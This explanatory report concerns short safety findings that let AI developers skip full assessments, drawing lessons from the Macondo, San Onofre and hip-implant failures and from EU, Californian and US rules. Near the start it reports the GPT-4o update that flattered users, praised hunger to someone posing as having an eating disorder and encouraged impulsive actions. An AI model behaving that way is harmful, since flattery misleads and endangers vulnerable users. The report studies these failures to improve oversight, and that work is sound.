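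The automated results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. The company released the update rather than hold it back because of a few testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

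OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Others concerned memory and fresher data.

OpenAI said the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with praise for hunger. Nobody appears to have measured how many people came to harm in those few days, so the evidence of damage is weaker here than in the other cases.

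A full assessment of dangerous capabilities would probably have missed the model's sycophancy, because tests for help with weapons or hacking do not measure flattery. A short test designed for sycophancy would have had a much better chance of catching it. OpenAI already had researchers working on related behaviour, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and publish known limitations with incremental updates. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Not every update needs a full assessment, but the size of a change to a model is a poor guide to the size of its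 effects on users.

### What the failures have in common

| Cause | Macondo | San Onofre | ASR XL hip | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | exclusion from the 1980s used for a much deeper well | major component handled like a routine change | high-risk implant on the short route | far-reaching change handled as a subtle one |
| Wrong baseline | spill record limited to US waters | safety report with no model of the original flow | predicates that nobody had shown to be safe | no earlier measurements of sycophancy |
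| Interacting changes | greater depth and newer technology | new tube layout and supports | three features never combined before | several training changes at once |
| Untested behaviour | a blowout at this site | vibration between tubes | wear over several years | sycophancy |
| Ignored doubts | research recommended in 2000 | disputed | recalled devices still allowed as predicates | testers' unease |

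The last entry for San Onofre is "disputed" because a petitioner told the NRC that Edison knew of design defects when it made its finding.

The untested behaviour matters most because it explains why a longer review might not have helped. The people who approved Macondo had hundreds of pages on the Gulf's environment, and OpenAI had a broad set of test scores, but neither had examined the specific thing that went wrong. A reviewer can look for this gap without repeating any tests, by listing the ways the project could cause serious harm and checking what evidence addresses each one.

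Interacting changes are harder to find because every part of the file can be correct. DePuy could point to an earlier device for each feature, and OpenAI had good results for each change. The remedy is to test the finished product as well as its parts. OpenAI did test the combined model, but those tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they could not reveal the interaction.

A wrong category usually looked reasonable to the people using it. By 2009 deepwater wells were common in the Gulf, and dozens of nuclear plants had replaced their steam generators under the short rule. Familiarity made the decision easier, but it was weak evidence that the new well or generator resembled the earlier ones. The former deputy head of the NRC's regional office said that inspections of new steam generators had once been "a huge deal" and had become routine over time.

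The testers' doubts about GPT-4o show how hard it is to act on a warning that nobody can quantify. Testers probably feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be harmless, and a company that delayed them all would release very little. But the company could still spend another day or two finding out what had bothered the testers. OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days of finishing the rollout, so a slightly longer trial with a small group might have revealed it, provided that somebody read the conversations as well as counting the ratings.

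### How often short findings fail

These four cases are almost no guide to how often short findings go wrong. Investigators studied them because something leaked, broke or upset many people. Nobody holds an inquiry when nothing happens after a short finding, and the paperwork may be only a page or two. Some mistaken findings also cause no visible damage, because the accident they failed to rule out never occurs.

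The nuclear industry has the best figures for ordinary cases. US operators make about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year under 10 CFR 50.59. The former director of reactor regulation told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that a review of 12 years of NRC inspections counted 138 findings of fault, all of low safety significance. At the current rate, operators would have made nearly 590,000 screenings and evaluations in those 12 years, or more than 4,000 for each fault found. But the inspectors saw only a small sample, and at San Onofre they missed serious gaps in a document they had selected, so the true rate of error must be higher.

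The record for steam generators is also mostly good. Of 65 plants that use them, 53 had replaced them under the short rule since 1989, and 6 had obtained a licence amendment first. The former director said the NRC had not had problems with the 53. Even if San Onofre was the only failure, that is about one in 50 for a major component, far worse than one would expect from the total for all changes. The failure rate can be low on average but much higher among the few decisions that matter most.

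*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 medical device recalls between 2005 and 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices had come through the shorter 510(k) route and 21 through full approval. These counts are not strong evidence against the shorter route, because many more devices use it. Dubin and colleagues (2021) counted about 28,000 510(k) clearances and 310 full approvals between 2008 and 2017. Companies later recalled about 11% of the cleared devices and 27% of the fully approved ones.

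The second comparison does not show that full review makes devices more dangerous. The FDA requires full review mainly for high-risk products such as heart valves, whose faults are more likely to lead to a recall. A fair test would send similar devices through both routes, which regulators do not do. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of mistakes in review, because many result from faults in manufacturing or labelling. Of 2,118 hip devices that the FDA authorised between 1976 and 2020, 246 (11.6%) were later recalled, but only 34 (1.6%) because of the implant's design.

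Any count of failures also depends on its date. Until January 2012, San Onofre would have been counted as a success, and an inspection report would have confirmed it.

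## How regulators treat a developer's claim that full review is unnecessary

AI regulators have only recently gained powers comparable to those of the nuclear inspectors who could request and read San Onofre's screening document. EU authorities will be able to overturn some short findings. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own safety rules or misleads the public. The US federal government offers developers a voluntary review.

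### The EU exemption for listed uses

The AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. Its Annex III classifies uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control as high-risk. Providers of systems for these uses, usually the companies that developed them, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

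Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid those requirements by concluding that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, any one of four conditions is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
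- it does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. In EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work.

Suppose a company sells software that copies details from job applicants' CVs into a standard form. The law firm Freshfields lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so the software could qualify for the exemption. If the company adds a score predicting each applicant's job performance, the software profiles people and loses the exemption, even if a recruiter still makes every decision.

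The exemption works much like a categorical exclusion in US environmental law. The provider has to show that its system belongs to a described class but doesn't have to measure the system's effects. The profiling rule resembles the US check for extraordinary circumstances but leaves the provider less discretion.

The conditions depend on what a system is for, so a provider might describe its product narrowly to meet them. The Commission's draft guidelines are meant to prevent this. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* explains that a disclaimer does not help if customers will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose. Freshfields adds that when several AI agents work together, a component stays outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and its work is strictly procedural or preparatory. The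 Commission was supposed to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### What the provider has to record

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale or into use, and give it to the national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to abolish this registration requirement in the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, but Parliament and the Council kept it.

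The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shortens the entry by deleting two items from the required information. These were a short summary of the provider's grounds and the member states where the system is available, according to the earlier list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The entry must still give the system's purpose, the condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is on the market.

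The database can show that a company considers its CV software a narrow procedural tool, but it doesn't give the company's reasons. According to the Omnibus's preamble, dropping the requirement to publish them reduces costs without weakening protection. The saving looks small, because the provider still has to write the full assessment and could summarise it in a paragraph. Authorities that screen construction projects under EU environmental law have to publish their reasons.

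### How an authority can overturn the exemption

Article 80 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, re-examine a provider's claim. An authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system is high-risk must evaluate it against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline and correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.

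The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. The maximum for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. Article 80 sets no fine for an honest misclassification that the provider corrects in time. This encourages providers to cooperate but gives them less reason to be careful at the start, because evasion is hard to prove. A dated assessment with real reasons would help a provider show that its mistake was honest, and a missing or empty one would help the authority argue that it was not.

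Authorities also have to find the doubtful cases. They may use the EU database to choose systems to check, but without a summary of each provider's grounds, they will have to request its file to see whether the reasoning is weak.

The Omnibus moves some of these cases to the AI Office. Except in areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, the Office has exclusive responsibility when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. If Google built recruitment software on Gemini, the AI Office would examine its claim to an exemption, but a national authority would normally examine the claim of a small company that built similar software on the same model.

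The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff, order access to a system and appoint outside experts. It can also impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. If a national authority asks it to step in, it has four months to say whether it will.

The AI Office can end an investigation by making a company's commitments legally binding. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The same three conditions would suit almost any short finding that depends on safeguards.

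None of this has much practical effect yet. Article 80 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the classification rules for listed uses until 2 December 2027, so authorities have no exemptions to overturn before then. A system already on the market by that date generally stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A company that launches in November 2027 can therefore avoid the rules at first, and any dispute would be about whether a later update was a significant change.

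### General-purpose models

The AI Act presumes that the most capable models pose systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold of 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will. Under Article 52, the developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The argument must be well substantiated, and if the Commission rejects it, all the duties for models with systemic risk apply.

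This rule gives a regulator the clearest say over a developer's short finding of any AI rule described here. The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission decides. By contrast, a developer that uses the code of practice's "similarly safe or safer" rule makes the finding itself and sends its reasons to the AI Office.

The European Commission has been able to act on such reasons since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. The Future of Life Institute lists these powers as requests for information, access to models, and recalls. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a suspected risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

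As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or recall under these powers. This is weak evidence of the quality of developers' findings, because a serious investigation could easily take longer than four months.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

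SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", prescribe any tests or set a danger threshold. Each developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to need a report, so the developer both writes and applies the rule. If the framework allows a short check for a lesser model and the developer describes that check honestly, the developer has done what SB 53 requires.

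SB 53 leaves developers less room to decide what counts as a frontier model. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, that reason would fail for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a small model distilled from a much larger one might need far less computation and so escape the reporting duty, however capable it was.

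Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general could argue that a developer failed to follow its framework or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances does not count as a violation. A developer whose short finding was reasonable but wrong is therefore fairly safe, much as a federal agency is when a judge defers to its environmental finding. But the agency has to produce its full record in court, while the developer's evidence may stay private unless the attorney general investigates. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the most likely to know that a published finding left something out.

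New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's approach. The state is creating an office to oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

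Congress could override parts of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards against misalignment.

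OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's interpretation but acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The company said the safety report published with the model had clarified the wording, and that it believed it had complied with the law. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its published framework violates the law, so the dispute over wording could have legal consequences. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not obviously cover that failure. If a developer can decide what a requirement means in the document that announces a release, it can narrow the requirement whenever it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 already lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30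 days of a material change. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it had revised its framework before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action since, so the allegation remains unproven.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, found the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He told Fortune that a company adopts a safety plan it chooses, may change it, and must not violate it or lie about it. Because companies choose their own plans, and specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, a company that wants to limit its legal risk has a reason to be vague. For example, Anthropic's old fourfold trigger would be easier to enforce than "significantly more capable".

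### The federal review of cyber capabilities

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a federal review of some models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

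Under the order, developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. The 30 days run up to this first limited release, not the public launch, though a developer could presumably arrange a general release straight after the review.

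A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is roughly the 20 business days that the EU code's drafters consider appropriate for most evaluations. It leaves time for one round of testing but little to investigate a surprising result or repeat a test that went wrong.

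Under the order, someone other than the developer decides whether a model is covered, which is not the case under most company policies. If a developer says its new model is too weak to matter, an agency with deep expertise in hacking can test that claim. The tests are classified, so the developer can't easily train a model to do well or badly on them. But outsiders can't check the tests, and officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate".

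The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that the NSA does not designate as covered could still pose biological risks, so a developer should not cite the NSA's decision as a general finding of safety. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or permit, so an unfavourable result would not stop a release. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a critic could not sue over a favourable result.

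Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes the order as significant because it is the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The law firm points to the institutions behind the voluntary scheme, since a future government could make the review compulsory more quickly if the tests, threshold and staff were already in place.

### No court ruling yet

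No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer was entitled to rely on a short safety finding. The closest cases concern injuries and deception. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes their claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o "prematurely" despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

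On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). It accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing safety warnings from its own staff (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These are allegations, and a court may never decide how much testing was enough, since many such cases settle.

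A judge would also treat a short finding differently in an injury case than in an environmental case, because the claimant in an injury case has to show that the product or the company's conduct caused the harm. The claimant's lawyers can demand internal messages, question the staff who ran the tests, and call experts to describe tests the company could have run. The finding would help the company if it dealt honestly with a tester's doubts, but it could become the claimant's strongest evidence if it ignored them.

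Only people with identifiable injuries can bring lawsuits of this kind. If a short finding wrongly cleared a model of biological weapons risk, nobody would have grounds for an injury claim until someone had used the model to cause harm.

### Penalties, prior notice and independent audits

| | Who can question the finding | Evidence available | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption for listed uses | national authorities or the AI Office | the provider's written assessment, the register and the system itself | full requirements, a deadline, fines |
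| EU rules for the most capable models | the Commission | reports, further information and its own tests | required safeguards, restriction, recall, fines |
| California's SB 53 | the attorney general | the framework, published reports and whistleblowers | up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal order of June 2026 | the NSA, if the developer takes part | classified cyber tests | none that binds the developer |

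Penalties deter a company only if they are large compared with what it saves. Suppose a full assessment costs $5 million, the invented figure used earlier, and a company with $20 billion in annual turnover considers skipping it unlawfully. A single $1 million penalty would cost less than the assessment, even if the company were certain to pay it. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, so skipping the assessment would lose the company money on average if its chance of paying the full fine were above about 0.8%. California's penalties can add up over several violations, and a public lawsuit would damage the company's reputation, but EU fines can deter much more strongly.

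Even a large penalty comes after the release. This delay matters less if the model runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can still withdraw it. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.

Prior notice lets officials object before a release if they have the staff to use it. The agency that approved BP's Macondo plan also had 30 days, but did not analyse a blowout at the site. The federal order at least lets officials run their own tests. California's report can be published on the day of the release, so it informs the public but gives no one time to intervene.

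An independent auditor can examine evidence that a company would not publish and has more time than an official with a 30-day deadline. EU law already uses audits for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under the Digital Services Act, these services must assess their own risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Omnibus makes those assessments and audits the starting point for examining the AI built into these services, and the AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

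The company pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. A yearly audit is also too slow to catch a single bad release. It is better suited to checking the screening rule, because an auditor could fully assess a random sample of the models the company cleared that year.

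## Writing a short finding and judging one

No AI rule sets out a complete procedure for a short finding. Many of the steps below come from the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and a few come from company documents such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The last column adds steps that go beyond those rules but that court cases, test statistics and past failures support.

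| Step | Existing rule | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe every change | EU code: report how the model differs from the developer's other models | count from the last full assessment, not the last release |
| 2. Choose a reference model | EU code: justify the choice to the AI Office | compare with the version whose risk somebody accepted |
| 3. Screen each risk separately | EU code | none |
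| 4. Set margins | EU code: leave a safety margin; OpenAI: fix score levels in advance | write down the margin for each comparison before testing |
| 5. Run the tests | EU code: test rigorously, with the tools users will have | test the exact version that will be released |
| 6. Record doubts and answer them | Anthropic: collect internal criticism of each Risk Report | publish each serious doubt with its answer |
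| 7. Decide | EU code: proceed only if the risk is acceptable | treat an unclear result as a reason for full assessment |
| 8. Publish | California's SB 53: large developers summarise their risk assessments | publish even where the EU code grants an exemption |
| 9. Set reopening conditions and an expiry date | EU code: name the foreseeable conditions that would undo the justification | add an end date |

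### Describing the release and choosing a reference

Suppose a developer fully assessed a model called Heron in March and now wants to release Heron Mini, a smaller model distilled from it. Heron Mini can read 1 million tokens at once, compared with Heron's 200,000, and has a browser that opens web pages, fills in forms and downloads files. The developer will offer Heron Mini only through its own chat app. The names and figures are invented.

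The product team knows the release best, so it lists the changes since March. The list has to cover tools, access and users as well as the model. It shows that Heron Mini will be free, while Heron requires a paid account. The EU code includes the number of users among possible sources of risk, and free accounts also make it easier for a banned user to return.

Experts then ask what each change would let an attacker do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, basic computer use may not need extra tests, but internet access changes how a model performs on the same test. The developer therefore has to consider the browser, which Heron Mini might use to look up newly disclosed software flaws. The longer context would let a user load dozens of biology papers at once.

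The reference is Heron as customers received it in March, without a browser. Giving Heron the new browser for the comparison would hide the increase in risk, even if it seems fairer. With the browser, Heron might solve 58% of a set of hacking challenges, which would make a score of 47% for Heron Mini look reassuring even though nobody has accepted the risk of Heron with a browser.

The developer screens each risk separately because Heron's clearance had a different basis for each. In March, the evaluators concluded that Heron could significantly help a novice make known biological weapons, and the developer accepted that risk only because filters block such requests. The evaluators judged Heron's hacking ability well below the danger threshold, with no special safeguards. This example assumes the developer also screens loss of control and harmful manipulation and clears both.

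### Setting margins and running the tests

Before anyone sees a score, the developer writes down how much better than Heron the new model can be and still pass. For biology, it sets the margin at zero, because any extra ability would make safety depend more on the filters. For hacking, it allows 3 percentage points, because Heron was far from the threshold.

These margins are judgments. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between current models and a danger threshold, but dropped it in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. A finding should still state its margin, as a rough estimate.

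The evaluators use a version of Heron Mini with its refusals trained away and the filters off, because they are comparing what the models can do. They also have to test the final version. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring ways to test an earlier snapshot and check automatically that later training has not changed the model too much, but these methods are not yet reliable.

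| Test | Heron | Heron Mini | Highest plausible difference (points) | Margin (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 400 questions | 61% | 48% | −7.3 | 0 | pass |
| Laboratory protocols, 500 questions | 70% | 62% | −3.1 | 0 | pass |
| Hacking, 200 challenges, browser off | 42% | 33% | −1.1 | 3 | pass |
| Hacking, 200 challenges, browser on | 42% | 47% | +13.2 | 3 | fail |

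The fourth column gives the upper 95% limit on the difference in scores (Heron Mini's minus Heron's), calculated by treating the two models' questions as separate samples. The biology tests ran with the browser on.

Heron Mini fails on hacking because the short test cannot rule out a gain of 13 points. The two hacking rows show that the evaluators would have cleared the model if they had tested it without its browser, a mistake a developer could easily make.

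### Answering doubts and deciding

During the biology tests, one evaluator notices that Heron Mini, given forty papers at once, drafts a more detailed laboratory protocol than Heron did from the few it could read. The scores don't reflect this. The developer pays a virologist for two days to compare the drafts without knowing which model wrote which. The virologist finds that Heron Mini copied the extra steps from the papers and left out the step where novices usually fail. The developer records the doubt, the virologist's answer and the reasons for it. If the virologist had been unable to decide, biology would have needed a full assessment too.

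The developer then clears Heron Mini for biological risk, provided the filters work, and sends only the cyber risk to full assessment. OpenAI has followed a similar principle, treating some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule that out. In the EU, the biological finding would save less work, because the code mainly waives outside checks.

The developer could also launch without the browser, since that version passed, and add the browser after the cyber assessment. This would work because the developer controls the chat app. If customers could connect their own browsing tools to the model, switching off the built-in one would achieve little. In this example the developer waits a month, and the full assessment finds the cyber risk acceptable.

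### When a finding may rest on safeguards

Heron Mini's biological clearance is a mitigated finding, like those that US agencies make about construction projects. The EU court that decided *People Over Wind* would not have counted the filters at the screening stage. The best reason to count them here is that Heron's full assessment already examined whether such filters were enough, so the short finding only has to show that they work as well on Heron Mini. A developer should not base a short finding on a safeguard that no full assessment has examined.

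The filters must first pass a test on this model. The EU code requires a safeguard to be tested more thoroughly the more a decision depends on it. Suppose evaluators send 600 disguised requests for weapons help and 12 get through, all hidden in documents of more than 500,000 tokens. Heron could not read documents that long, so tests on that model could not have revealed the weakness. The developer changes the filters to scan long documents in overlapping pieces and sends 600 new requests, none of which get through.

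That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer therefore also has to monitor use. If it closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 2.5% per account. An attacker can keep opening free accounts, though, so the developer decides to answer advanced biology questions only for users who have verified their identity.

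The safeguards must also stay in force. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with those in its Risk Reports or to track and report notable changes, generally in a later Risk Report, which could come months after the change. A short finding that depends on a filter should lapse the day the developer removes or weakens that filter. The finding should also list anyone the filter doesn't cover, because Anthropic's plans include exemptions for trusted users.

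Finally, the developer needs to choose a fallback in advance. If someone finds a reliable way past the filters, the developer could set Heron Mini to refuse all advanced virology questions until engineers fix the problem, or take the model offline. The EU code tells developers to restrict or withdraw a model when necessary, but doesn't require them to specify a fallback for each safeguard.

### Publishing the finding and setting its end

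The published finding for Heron Mini could fit on one page:

> This finding covers Heron Mini 1.0, released on 15 July and offered only in our chat app. We compared it with Heron as released in March. The changes are a smaller model, a context of 1 million tokens, a browser and free accounts. We clear it by comparison for biological risk, provided that the filters and identity checks remain in force. We attach the test results, the margins (set on 20 May), and one evaluator's doubt with our answer. We do not clear it by comparison for cyber risk, so we attach the full assessment. We will reopen this finding if more than 3 of 600 weekly test requests get past the filters, if we add a tool or let users fine-tune the model, if we exempt anyone from the filters, or if new evidence undermines Heron's own assessment. The finding expires on 15 January. If we have not renewed it by then, we will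 complete the full biological assessment or withdraw the model. The chief safety officer signed this finding on 14 July, and the head of product certified the list of changes.

The reopening conditions are observable events, because a condition like "if risks materially change" would leave the developer to decide whether anything had happened. The expiry date covers developments that the listed events would miss, such as better prompting methods. The last sentence of that paragraph is needed because a developer could otherwise let the date pass and carry on.

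The developer also keeps the complete file, including failed tests. The EU code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

### If the developer publishes the weights

Now suppose the developer wants to let anyone download Heron Mini. The biological finding would no longer hold, even with the same scores, because it depends on safeguards that users could remove. The developer would need either a reference that was safe without safeguards or a full assessment.

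Evaluators would also have to train Heron Mini further on biology and hacking, as a capable user might, and test the result. Charnock and colleagues consider access for this kind of training especially valuable for models that users can modify. The margin would also have to allow for years of improvement in tools and training methods, because the developer could not withdraw the downloaded copies when the finding expired.

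Under the decision rule, the ability to withdraw a model can determine whether the assessment is worth doing. With the invented figures used earlier for screening, the break-even loss was about $865 million. Suppose Heron Mini's average loss would be $1.2 billion if nobody could withdraw it, and that withdrawing it in time would halve this to $600 million. The rule would then favour skipping the assessment for the chat app version, which can be withdrawn, but doing it for the downloadable one.

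A developer can reduce the risk by offering the model online first and publishing the weights later, which the EU code gives as an example of a safeguard. This reveals problems that appear gradually in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that reversible releases help less with sudden, severe harm. Several months online without incident would therefore be weak evidence that nobody could use the weights to build a weapon.

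### Who should sign and who should check

The product team should describe the release but not clear it, because the team gains from an early launch. The EU code doesn't specify who must approve a comparison with a reference model. It presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, an executive in charge of research or products manages the risk, another executive without those duties monitors how the company handles it, and an internal auditor or someone similar reports to the board.

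At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives make the final decision. Anthropic's executives receive colleagues' criticism of the draft Risk Report before they decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive that criticism too.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that one accountable decision-maker is better than responsibility spread across several teams, which is a fair objection to requiring many signatures. A separate safety officer could address this by being the only person to sign the finding and having the power to order a full assessment. The chief executive could also order one, but would need the board's agreement to skip one the officer had ordered.

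An outside evaluator can catch what everyone inside the company has overlooked, but may not have enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, and usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. For a short finding, a week is better spent checking the list of changes, the reference and the raw results, and rerunning one important test. To do this, evaluators need to see the company's own results. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

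Neither company gives outsiders this role for every release. OpenAI says it "may" seek outside experts. Anthropic requires that its external reviewers have no financial interest in the company and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, but those reviews cover Risk Reports, and Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment.

Random audits would show how often short findings are wrong, which none of these reviewers can learn from checking one file. After the safety officer has signed, an outsider would pick some of the cleared releases at random, and evaluators would carry out the full assessment the developer skipped. Suppose a developer clears 20 releases a year, two of them on wrong findings. Auditing four of the 20 would cost $20 million at the invented price of $5 million each. If a full assessment always exposed a wrong finding, the audits would have a 37% chance of catching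 at least one in a year and about a 75% chance over three years.

If audits were random, the people writing findings would not know which ones would be audited, so they would have a reason to take care with all of them. But an audit after release can come too late to prevent harm, so when a model's weights will be published, findings should be selected for audit before the release. None of the EU code, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework requires random audits. The closest practice the Frontier Model Forum describes is that developers sometimes run extra evaluations to check their earlier conclusions.

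### Questions for an outside reader

A reader can start by comparing the finding with the product announcement. Companies advertise changes such as new tools, longer context and free access, and if the finding doesn't mention one of them, probably nobody screened it. But a developer may also have to withhold details that would help an attacker. An omission is less worrying when the developer discloses it, as Anthropic promises to do for every redaction in its Risk Reports.

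| Question | Sign of failure in the document |
|---|---|
| Did the developer decide before the release? | the finding has no date, or a date after the launch |
| Does it cover every change? | it describes the model's size and scores but not its tools, access or users |
| Did the reference model have its own full assessment of this risk? | the finding cites a model that was itself cleared by comparison, or an old report that never tested the risk |
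| Did evaluators test what customers will get? | the scores come from an earlier snapshot, or from tests without the new tools |
| Could the tests have detected a dangerous increase? | it reports "no significant difference" without the number of questions or a margin |
| Who disagreed, and what was the answer? | it mentions no doubts, or answers a specific criticism with a general assurance |
| Which safeguards does the conclusion need? | it calls them "robust" but gives no results for this model and no fallback |
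| What would end the finding? | the conditions depend on words such as "material", and there is no expiry date |
| Who could have stopped the release? | only the product team signed, or the outside evaluator saw no raw results |
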